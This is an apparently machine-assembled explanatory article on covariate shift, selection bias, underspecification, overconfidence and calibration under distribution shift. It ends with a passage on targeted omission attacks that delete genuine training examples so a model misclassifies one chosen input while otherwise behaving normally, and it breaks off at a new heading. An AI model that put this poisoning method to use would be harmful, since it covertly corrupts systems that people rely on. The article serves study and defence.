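# Covariate shift and adversarially selected training data: how learned systems fail on new inputs, what can be guaranteed and which defences work

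## Training data, new inputs and the kinds of mismatch between them

Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a learned system was trained on and the inputs it receives in use, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. The term goes back to a 2000 paper by the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The mismatch is often accidental, as when a hospital buys software that was developed using data from another hospital's patients. Someone who controls which examples enter the training set can also create it deliberately, by leaving some out so that the system fails where they want it to. Much of the same mathematics applies to both cases.

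### Learning from examples

In supervised learning, a program learns a rule from examples that each pair an input x, usually a list of measured features, with the right answer, a label y. In the papaya example from *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), x records a fruit's colour and softness, y is 1 if the papaya is tasty and 0 otherwise, and the training data are papayas that somebody has already tasted. The learning algorithm picks a rule from its hypothesis class, the set of functions it can choose among, such as all straight lines through the colour-softness plane or all settings of a particular neural network. It typically picks one that makes few mistakes on the training examples. The problem is realizable if the class contains the true rule, and the class is misspecified if it does not. For example, a class of straight lines is misspecified if the tasty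 papayas form a ring in the middle of the plane, and more training data would not help.

Standard theory assumes that all examples, past and future, are independent draws from a single distribution P. The error of a rule h under P is the probability that h gets such a draw wrong:

err_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P

Nobody can compute this exactly, so developers estimate it by setting some labelled examples aside, training on the rest, and counting the mistakes on the held-out examples. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It works because the algorithm had no chance to adapt to the held-out examples.

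But the user wants to know err_Q(h), where Q is the distribution of inputs in use. The held-out examples come from the same pool as the training examples and share that pool's peculiarities. A low held-out error is therefore good evidence about error on P, but it is evidence about error on Q only if there is further reason to think that Q resembles P, or that the model does equally well where they differ.

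### Two kinds of scanner

Suppose a developer trains a model to detect a disease from 10,000 scans, of which 98% come from fixed machines (group A) and 2% from portable machines (group B). The model is wrong on 1% of group A scans and 30% of group B scans. A new hospital, where 40% of scans come from portable machines, then installs the model.

| Group | Share under P | Share under Q | Model's error | w(x) |
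|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fixed machines | 98% | 60% | 1% | about 0.61 |
| B, portable machines | 2% | 40% | 30% | 20 |

The error under P is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30% = 1.58%. Under Q, the same model's error is 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 30% = 12.6%, about eight times as high. A bigger test set would not have helped. With 2,000 held-out scans the developer would measure 1.58% give or take roughly half a percentage point, and 200,000 scans would only narrow the interval around a figure that is a poor guide to the error at the new hospital. However, group B supplies 2% of the held-out scans and 38% of the mistakes, which the developer would have seen by recording the machine type and breaking the errors down by it.

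The last column is the density ratio, w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more likely an input is under Q than under P. For group B it is 0.40/0.02 = 20, and for group A it is 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. Multiplying each group's contribution to the error under P by its ratio and adding the results gives the error under Q, 12.6%. This identity makes correction by weights possible. The identity requires P to have support wherever Q does. If the training pool had contained no portable scans, the held-out error would have been 1%, while the error at the new hospital could have been anything from 0.6% to 40.6%.

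In *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026) cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers used data from three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the United States adopted the model, and critics later faulted it for generalizing poorly. Those hospitals could have differed from the original three systems through several kinds of mismatch, and the poor performance alone does not show which kind caused it.

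### What can change

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

Pr(x, y) = Pr(y | x) Pr(x) = Pr(x | y) Pr(y)

Each of the standard kinds of shift changes one factor and holds its partner fixed.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution Pr(x) changes but Pr(y | x) does not. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual medical example, in which patient demographics differ between hospitals but symptoms indicate the same diseases everywhere. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, uses the example of smoking. A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits, and then a public smoking ban changes the population's habits. The risk for someone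 with given habits stays the same, because other people's quitting does not affect it (Storkey sets passive smoking aside).

Label shift, which Storkey calls prior probability shift, changes Pr(y) but leaves Pr(x | y) the same. For example, a disease may become more common while diseased lungs look the same as before. This changes Pr(y | x), the probability of a label given an input. Suppose a shadow appears on 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones. If 1% of patients have the disease, a scan with the shadow is diseased about 8% of the time, but if 10% have it, this rises to 50%. A model that learned the first probability is badly wrong in the second setting. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can easily correct the model's predictions with Bayes' rule.

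The labelling rule can also change, which people call concept shift or concept drift. For example, doctors might adopt a new diagnostic criterion, so that scans that used to count as healthy now count as diseased. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) calls this perhaps the hardest of the three to adapt to, because Pr(y | x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. Unlabelled inputs from the new setting may not reveal the change, since the scans can look the same as before.

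The type of mismatch depends partly on what the developer recorded. Suppose that a faint shadow is equally common on scans from fixed and portable machines, but means disease 10% of the time on a fixed-machine scan and 50% of the time on a portable one, because portable machines go to patients too ill to leave their beds. If the input includes the machine type, the move to the new hospital is covariate shift, because both percentages also hold there. If the input is only the image, and the machine type cannot be inferred from it, then a shadow means disease 10.8% of the time under P and 26% under Q. The rule then appears to have changed, even though the patients and machines are the same as when the machine type was recorded.

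### How examples get into the sample

A selection indicator S makes this more precise. Picture a large population with distribution Q, and let S = 1 for each example that enters the training set and S = 0 for each that does not. P is then Q given S = 1. For Liu, Wang and Altman, Q might be the population of the United States and S might mark whether a person attended one particular hospital. Bayes' rule gives the relation between input and label that a learner sees in the sample:

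Pr(y | x, S = 1) = Pr(y | x) × Pr(S = 1 | x, y) / Pr(S = 1 | x)

The mismatch depends on the fraction at the end. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) classifies the possible cases by what S depends on.

If S depends on neither x nor y, the sample is a smaller random draw from Q. Statisticians call this case "missing completely at random".

If S depends only on x, the fraction equals 1 and the sample follows the true rule. This is covariate shift, which corresponds to what statisticians call data missing at random. The density ratio becomes Pr(S = 1)/Pr(S = 1 | x). In the scanner example, if the new hospital's mix of scans represents the population, a fixed-machine scan was about 33 times as likely to enter the training set as a portable one.

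A learner can fail to recover a rule even when the sample preserves it. Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, by making people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. For logistic regression, which models Pr(y | x) directly, the gap between biased and unbiased training shrank as the sample grew. Naive Bayes, which assumes that the features are independent given the label, got worse as the biased sample grew.

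If S depends only on y, the fraction is no longer 1, but Pr(x | y) stays the same. The result is label shift, which a developer can undo by correcting the label proportions. In the remaining case, which is worse, S depends on both x and y, or on something unrecorded that is also related to y. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

This case is common in medicine, where outcomes are often recorded only for patients whom somebody chose to test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) discusses this problem as selective labels. Suppose that 10% of patients with a certain type of scan have the disease, and that doctors, relying partly on bedside impressions they don't record, order a follow-up test for 60% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy. Of every 100 such patients, 6 diseased and 18 healthy ones are tested, so the disease rate among patients with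 labels is 6/(6 + 18), or 25%. More data collected this way will only make the estimate of 25% more precise. The held-out set will also show a rate of about 25%, because the same doctors selected those patients too. Weighting by the density ratio doesn't help either, because it changes how much this type of scan counts but not the disease rate among the labelled patients who have it.

Economists met the problem decades earlier. Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, treated it as a case of a missing explanatory variable, and the working paper behind the article, Heckman (1977), *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, sets out the reasoning for the wages of married women. There are two equations. A woman's wage is X₁β₁ + U₁, where U₁ stands for everything about her wage that the recorded variables miss. The wage is observable only if she works, which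 happens when X₂β₂ + U₂ > 0. Among working women the average wage is therefore

X₁β₁ + E(U₁ | U₂ > −X₂β₂)

If U₁ and U₂ are independent, the second term is zero and the analyst loses only some precision. If the same unrecorded qualities affect both the wage and the decision to work, the term varies from woman to woman, and a regression that omits it includes its effect in the coefficients of other variables. Having children affects whether a woman works, so in a sample of working women, children can appear to lower wages even if they have no effect on wages.

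Heckman corrects the bias by estimating the missing term and adding it back to the regression. When U₁ and U₂ are jointly normal, the term is proportional to a known function of the probability of selection, which the analyst can estimate from data on who works and who does not. The method therefore requires the normality assumption and some record of the people left out of the sample. Zadrozny adds that it works only for linear regression. The bias is not always large where one would expect it. In survey data for women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found evidence of selection bias in the equations for labour supply but little in the equation for hourly wages.

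The same problem affects newer statistical tools such as prediction-powered inference, which combines a small labelled sample with a model's predictions on a large unlabelled one. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a test in which the outcome under study was house price, and expensive houses were more likely than cheap ones to have a recorded price. All six methods compared gave biased estimates, and the bias generally grew as the selection got stronger.

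Covariate-shift methods sometimes help even when the covariate-shift assumption fails. In *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2006), Huang, Smola and colleagues selected tumour records by diagnosis alone, which breaks the assumption, and their weighting method still beat unweighted training. But they also note that the problem is unsolvable for two arbitrary distributions, so the theory does not guarantee such a result. Ulichney and Coston point out that the observed data cannot test whether selection ignores the outcome once x is known, or whether the rule is the same in both places. Testing either would require the missing labels. A claim that a mismatch is "only" covariate shift therefore rests on knowing how the data came about.

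Researchers define "sample selection bias" in conflicting ways. Zadrozny uses it for selection that depends only on the input x, Storkey reserves it for selection that depends on the output y, and Huang and colleagues use it for any mismatch between the training and test distributions, including covariate shift.

### Who selects

Most selection of training data happens without anyone designing it. Zadrozny's example is a model of where an animal species lives, trained on records from the regions that are easiest to reach. People also select themselves, as the women in Heckman's example did by choosing to work. This kind of selection does real damage when it depends on y or on unrecorded facts, but nothing steers it towards the inputs where the damage would be greatest.

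Dataset builders select examples on purpose, usually with good intentions. Storkey gives the example of cleaning handwriting data by discarding illegible characters. If people write some letters less clearly than others, this selection depends on the label. Builders also discard examples of common classes to balance a dataset. That selection depends on the label too, but it is mostly harmless because they know the discard rate and can correct for it. Heckman gives an older case, in which analysts of married women's work kept only families that had stayed together throughout the survey.

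An adversary who chooses the training data can make S depend on anything, including the labels, the learning algorithm and the rest of the sample. Accidental selection tends to act on one example at a time, whereas an adversary can choose the whole set for its combined effect. In the scanner example, removing 200 of the 10,000 scans would eliminate group B from the pool. If this happened before the developer split off a test set, the held-out error would fall from 1.58% to 1%. An attack that only removes genuine examples is called an omission attack. S does not cover an adversary's power to insert or alter examples, because it only marks genuine examples as kept or left out.

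Finally, an adversary may choose the test inputs even when nobody has tampered with the training data. A spammer who rewords a message until it gets past the filter has changed x, but the message is still spam, so this is covariate shift in which the adversary chooses Q. In the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amir Globerson and coworkers model a version of it as a two-player game, where one side builds a classifier and the other deletes the features whose loss hurts the classifier most. The 12.6% error at the new hospital no longer applies in this setting, because it assumed a fixed mix of machines. An adversary who can send only portable scans raises the error to 30%, and one who can find a single scan that the model misreads and send it repeatedly raises it to 100%.

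## How a biased sample produces confident errors

The model in the scanner example does much worse on portable scans than on fixed-machine ones. Covariate shift leaves the true rule unchanged, so a model that had learned it would do about equally well on both, unless portable scans are harder to read. Models fail to learn the rule for several reasons, and more training data from P removes only some of them. The model's confidence often stays high on the inputs it gets wrong, so users get no warning.

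### A rule that is too simple

Suppose the true rule is y = x², without noise, and the hypothesis class contains only straight lines. If the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the line with the smallest mean squared error is y = x − 1/6. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 3, the best line is y = 5x − 37/6. Each line fits its own interval well, with a root mean square error of 0.075. But the first line has a root mean square error of 4.2 between 2 and 3, about 56 times as large. At x = 2.5 it gives 2.33, while the true value is 6.25.

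The usual measures of uncertainty do not reveal the problem. With 10,000 training points between 0 and 1, the textbook formula for a 95% prediction interval at x = 2.5 gives roughly 2.19 to 2.48. The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line and sets the interval's width from the small errors in the training data. A million points would give nearly the same interval, because more data from P only bring the fitted line closer to x − 1/6, which is the wrong line for Q. A false assumption of this kind probably also explains why naive Bayes got worse in Zadrozny's test as the biased sample grew.

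A class that includes parabolas would solve the problem, since three points from either interval are enough to recover y = x² exactly. Someone who has to use a straight line can still choose a better one by giving more weight to any training examples that resemble the test inputs.

### Many rules that fit equally well

A richer class, however, may contain many functions that agree on P and disagree on Q. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from P.

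Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast, where the input is the date and P covers only the early weeks. In the standard model, infected people pass the disease on at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. For example, infections grow by about 22% a day whether β = 0.7 and D = 2 or β = 0.25 and D = 20. But the first epidemic peaks with about 5% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 48%. Even though the true rule is in the class and the data have no noise, the forecast depends on the arbitrary value of D from which the fitting program starts its search. More counts from the early weeks would hardly help, but counts from near the peak or clinical data on how long patients stay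 infectious would.

Neural networks have far more adjustable numbers than an epidemic model, and D'Amour and colleagues found the same ambiguity in them. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number from which the program derives the initial weights and its other random choices. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones.

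The effect was weaker for ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Average accuracy varied between copies only about twice as much on ObjectNet as on ordinary images. Two copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes.

Underspecification can affect confidence as well as accuracy. In another test, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease on images from four types of camera. Two of the copies had predicted probabilities that matched the true disease rates about equally well on all four types, but differed markedly on a fifth type absent from training. Results from the original cameras could not have shown which copy to trust on the new one.

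An attacker can exploit this ambiguity. For a simplified type of network, D'Amour and colleagues calculated that a small, well-chosen shift of the test inputs can triple the error of one trained copy while barely affecting another copy with the same error on P. The attacker needs to know the random weights of the targeted copy.

More data from P fixes underspecification only where P has support. The scanner model was trained on just 200 portable scans. A million scans from the same source would include 20,000 portable scans, probably enough to rule out many of the functions that fit the fixed-machine scans but fail on portable ones. If the source had no portable machines, even a billion scans would not rule those functions out.

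### Shortcuts and two hospital cases

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the label under P but not under Q. This can happen even with unlimited data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carry information from the doctor's examination that the rest of the image may lack, so a classifier that ignored them would do worse on P, however much data from P it was trained on.

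In other cases, a predictor without the shortcut would be just as accurate, and which one training produces depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT, with different random seeds, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. But the versions differed in how strongly they associated professions with men or women. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

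In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut in chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a hospital network in Indiana. The share of images counted as positive for pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

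A network trained to detect pneumonia in images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Most of the higher figure came from telling the hospitals apart. Scoring each image only by the pneumonia rate of its hospital gave 0.861. Within a single hospital, where telling hospitals apart cannot help, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. A second network, trained to identify an image's source, was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image made this easy, but most other parts of the image were enough by themselves.

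To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
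| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model scored higher on held-out images from the same two hospitals when the hospital was a better predictor of the diagnosis. On the Indiana images, all four unbalanced models scored below the balanced one. The Indiana data contain only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures in the last column are uncertain (0.641 could be anything from about 0.55 to 0.73). The gaps between the last two columns are clearer, and were statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets. Because the hospital does predict pneumonia in the pooled data, more images from the same mixture would strengthen the model's reliance on it. Balancing the pneumonia rates between the hospitals removed the gap, but this requires someone to suspect that the hospital is the cause.

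The original network, trained on all the available images from both hospitals, scored higher in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone (0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725), though with so few cases the difference may be due to chance. Pooling the data may have improved performance at the new hospital somewhat, while making the held-out score far too high. Besides the covariate shift, the labelling standards differed. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted a case as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sources.

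The Epic Sepsis Model is an example from actual use. Its developer built and validated it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalizations, and the model's AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than the developer had reported. In the same study, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

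Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. A later comparison of hospitals, summarized in the university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model, so in at least one test it did worse than guessing.

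The second version, released in November 2022, did better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 in 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems, although most alerts were still false. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that the first version was a regression with the same fixed coefficients at every hospital. The second is a more flexible model that trains on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Because the update addressed misspecification, the difference between P and Q, and the disputed labels all at once, it is hard to say which change helped.

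### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network gives high confidence to its predictions on inputs far from its training data. These networks therefore don't make up for bad answers on unfamiliar inputs by giving them low confidence, as a classifier in principle could.

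A classifier network computes a score f_k(x) for each class k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_k(x)) by their sum over all classes. The largest probability is the network's confidence. The theorem applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The proof has three steps.

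1. As long as the same units stay positive, the network only multiplies by constants and adds constants, so each score is a linear function of x plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and in each region it computes f(x) = Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. The regions are convex, which means that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it.
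2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that αx moves outwards along a ray. A ray that has left a convex region can never come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves.
3. In this last region the score of class k is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V and ⟨v_k, x⟩ is its inner product with x. If one class has the largest inner product, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

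The last step fails only if two classes tie for the largest inner product. If no two rows of V are identical, ties occur only for a vanishingly small set of directions, hence the theorem's "almost any x". Confidence can rise quickly with α. If there are two classes and one leads the other by α, its probability is 1/(1 + exp(−α)), which is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10.

This argument does not depend on the training data, so adding more cannot change the conclusion. Temperature scaling, a popular correction that divides all scores by a constant T, does not help either, because the lead then grows like α/T, still without limit.

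Hein and colleagues checked the prediction by scaling up random noise images. The median factor needed to produce 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

Pixel values have a maximum, so real images cannot move infinitely far away, which limits the theorem in practice. High confidence on unfamiliar images is still common. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and classified 91% of them correctly. Its average confidence was still 80% on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. When the researchers adjusted noise images to raise the network's confidence, it reached 100%.

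The proposed remedy was to add noise images to the training data, search near each one for the version that the network classified with the highest confidence, and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the classes on that version. Average confidence on house numbers fell to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test images. But on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other kinds of objects, average confidence stayed at 76%. Training on noise therefore did little to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, and such inputs are probably more common in practice.

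High confidence far from the training data is a consequence of the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data, because all the bumps fade. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a network, keeps the scores bounded and so prevents confidence from tending to 1. But a bounded score can still correspond to 99% confidence. Their method adds a class for unfamiliar inputs. The score for this class grows with the square of the network's internal features, so it eventually exceeds the scores for the ordinary classes.

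### Averaging over plausible models

If many functions fit the training data but disagree elsewhere, averaging their predictions should turn that disagreement into low confidence. Bayesian neural networks do this. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights, and use the training data to update it to a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. They then average the predictions of networks drawn from the posterior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead looks for the single most probable setting of the weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution.

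Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues compared Bayesian model averaging with a MAP network in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). For the averaging, they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive sampling method that approximates the posterior closely. Averaging was more than five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but 25 points less accurate on the most heavily pixelated images (44% against 69%).

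Their explanation starts with handwritten digits, where the corner pixels are black (zero) in every training image. The weights that multiply these pixels have no effect on training predictions, so the data provide no information about them. Their posterior is therefore the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random weights there. If noise makes the corner pixels of a test image nonzero, these weights add a random amount to each sampled network's internal signals. The MAP network is unaffected because the penalty on large weights has pushed its unused weights to zero.

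In a linear model, the random amounts cancel out in the average, and the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. A ReLU unit, however, passes on positive amounts and cuts off negative ones, so the average prediction of a ReLU network changes with the brightness of the corner pixel.

The same happens with any exact linear dependence among the inputs. Suppose two features always satisfy x₁ + x₂ = 1 in the training data. Adding c to the weights of both features and subtracting c from the unit's constant term changes the unit's input by c(x₁ + x₂) − c, which is zero for every training example. The training data therefore don't constrain c, and its posterior is the same as its prior. If a test input has x₁ + x₂ = 1.5, the unit's input changes by 0.5c, a random amount. In general, Izmailov and colleagues prove that if the training inputs lie in a plane of lower dimension than the input space,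 averaging is sensitive to any movement off this plane, while the MAP solution is unaffected by it. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over the image, the dependence has to hold within the patches the filter covers.

The experiments fit this account. The Bayesian average performed much worse with noise along the 50 directions in which the training digits vary least, but the MAP network was hardly affected. With noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust. Rotating or shifting an image largely preserves the dependencies, and the Bayesian networks remained competitive on these images. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, avoid the problem because each member is approximately a MAP solution.

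The proposed remedy is a different prior for the first layer of weights. Its covariance matrix is αΣ + εI, where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α is a scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small number, so the variance is no longer the same in all directions. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε, so the sampled weights stay close to zero. This prior improved accuracy on most kinds of corruption and often made the Bayesian average as accurate as an ensemble. However, the average was still less accurate than the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the new prior alone gave little improvement for a convolutional network on digits. All these experiments used small networks because the sampling takes so much computation.

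If a dependence appears only because the sample is small, more data from P will probably break it. More data will not help if the dependence holds throughout P, as with corner pixels that are always black. Sampling the posterior more accurately will not help either, because the weights in those directions are random under the exact posterior too.

### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

Calibration means that stated confidence matches accuracy, but accuracy depends on which inputs arrive. Suppose the scanner model gives every diagnosis a confidence of 98.4%. Under P it is right 98.4% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. At the new hospital it is right 87.4% of the time, so its confidence is 11 percentage points too high. As with the held-out error, more data from P would not reveal the gap.

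Researchers usually measure such gaps with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. In the scanner example, the error is 0 under P and 11 points under Q. A model with a low error can still be uninformative, since assigning 98.4% confidence to every scan does not help identify the wrong diagnoses.

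*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard early study, by Ovadia and coworkers (2019), for the finding that corrections made after training, such as temperature scaling, perform poorly under distribution shift. These corrections are tuned to held-out data from P. Xie and colleagues also found that calibration can get worse during training even on P itself. In image classifiers and a language model, calibration error reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The rise came from further passes over the same data, not from additional examples.

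*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) measures how far language models' calibration carries over to unfamiliar tasks. The researchers trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They rewarded one version of each model only for correct answers. They trained another with the CALIBER method, which also rewards stating accurate probabilities of success, both before reasoning about a problem and after answering it. They then tested the models on new problems of the same kind and on three other sets of questions: GPQA (graduate-level science), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short but difficult factual questions). The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

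| Test questions | 7B, accuracy rewards only | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, accuracy rewards only | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21.1 | 2.8 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| GPQA | 60.9 | 9.3 | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA | 31.7 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA | 78.9 | 29.6 | 94.2 | 39.9 |

The 30B model trained only for accuracy answered 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but its average stated confidence was about 99%. Training for calibration on mathematics improved calibration on every other test set, and the larger model was almost as well calibrated on GPQA as on mathematics. On SimpleQA, where accuracy fell furthest, its calibration error was still about 18 times as large as on mathematics. The mathematics results may look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which stage of training to report.

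How well calibration transfers seems to depend on the details of training. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) also trained only on mathematics, using a method in which the model states its confidence before it answers. Calibration error in a model with 3 billion parameters fell from 54 to 9 points on mathematics and from 66 to 14 points on TriviaQA and SimpleQA together. But when Finlay and colleagues applied a simplified version of this method to their own models, calibration error on TriviaQA and SimpleQA averaged about 40 points for the smaller model and 47 for the larger. Li and colleagues also tested probes, small networks that predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer will be right. Probes trained on mathematics improved calibration there, but did not reliably improve it on programming and factual questions.

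Confidence can also be measured by how often a model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, rather than by the confidence it states. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 685,000 responses from up to 20 language models to science and mathematics questions. The models' stated confidence mostly clustered at a few high values and, in models trained to follow instructions, had no correlation with accuracy. The share of ten attempts with the same final answer was well calibrated. However, the study did not separate familiar from unfamiliar questions. Agreement can only reveal errors that vary between attempts, and a model that has learned a shortcut may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

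## Attacks that only remove or select genuine examples

An attacker who cannot forge training data may still be able to delete some of it. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who wants a model to misclassify one particular input, the target. The attacker sees the training set and can remove a limited number of examples, but cannot add or alter any and does not change the target. To avoid suspicion, the attacker also wants the model to work as before on all other inputs.

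### Omission as covariate shift

Barash and colleagues treat omission as a covariate shift that the attacker chooses. Let Q be the natural distribution of inputs, and let a fixed rule f label each input 1 or −1. The attacker draws a ball around the target, whose label is −1, and deletes every input in the ball with that label. The remaining inputs follow the training distribution P. The attacker uses the labels to choose what to delete but does not change them, so this is still covariate shift. Weighting by the density ratio cannot undo the shift, because P has no support on the deleted inputs.

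Their theorem covers any learner that, given enough data from any distribution, reliably comes close to the lowest error achievable in its hypothesis class. In the realizable case that lowest error is zero, so the learner's rule g has error below some small ε. The argument has four steps.

1. The learner's guarantee holds for every distribution, so it holds for P. The rule g is therefore wrong on less than ε of P.
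2. Deleting some inputs makes none of the others rarer. Among the inputs that remain, g is therefore wrong on less than ε of Q as well.
3. The remaining inputs in the ball all have the label 1. If they make up more than γ of Q, then g gives the label 1 to more than γ − ε of Q inside the ball.
4. Any further mistakes must fall on the deleted inputs. If these make up less than γ′ of Q, the total error under Q is less than ε + γ′.

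For example, suppose ε is 0.5%, and inputs in the ball with the label 1 make up 2% of all inputs, while those with the label −1 make up just under 0.1%. After the attack, the inputs in the ball that g labels as 1 make up at least 1.5% of all inputs, and g's overall error stays below 0.6%.

The theorem does not quite prove that the attack succeeds with high probability, although Barash and colleagues present it as proof of this. The inputs in step 3 do have the label 1, so a learner with the full data would label them the same way. After the attack, the training data looks the same as it would if every input in the ball had the label 1, so the learner has no reason to treat the target differently. Whether it then mislabels the target depends on how it generalizes from the remaining examples. Most learners give similar inputs the same label, so the attack should often work when examples of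 the other class are close by.

### Removing the nearest neighbours

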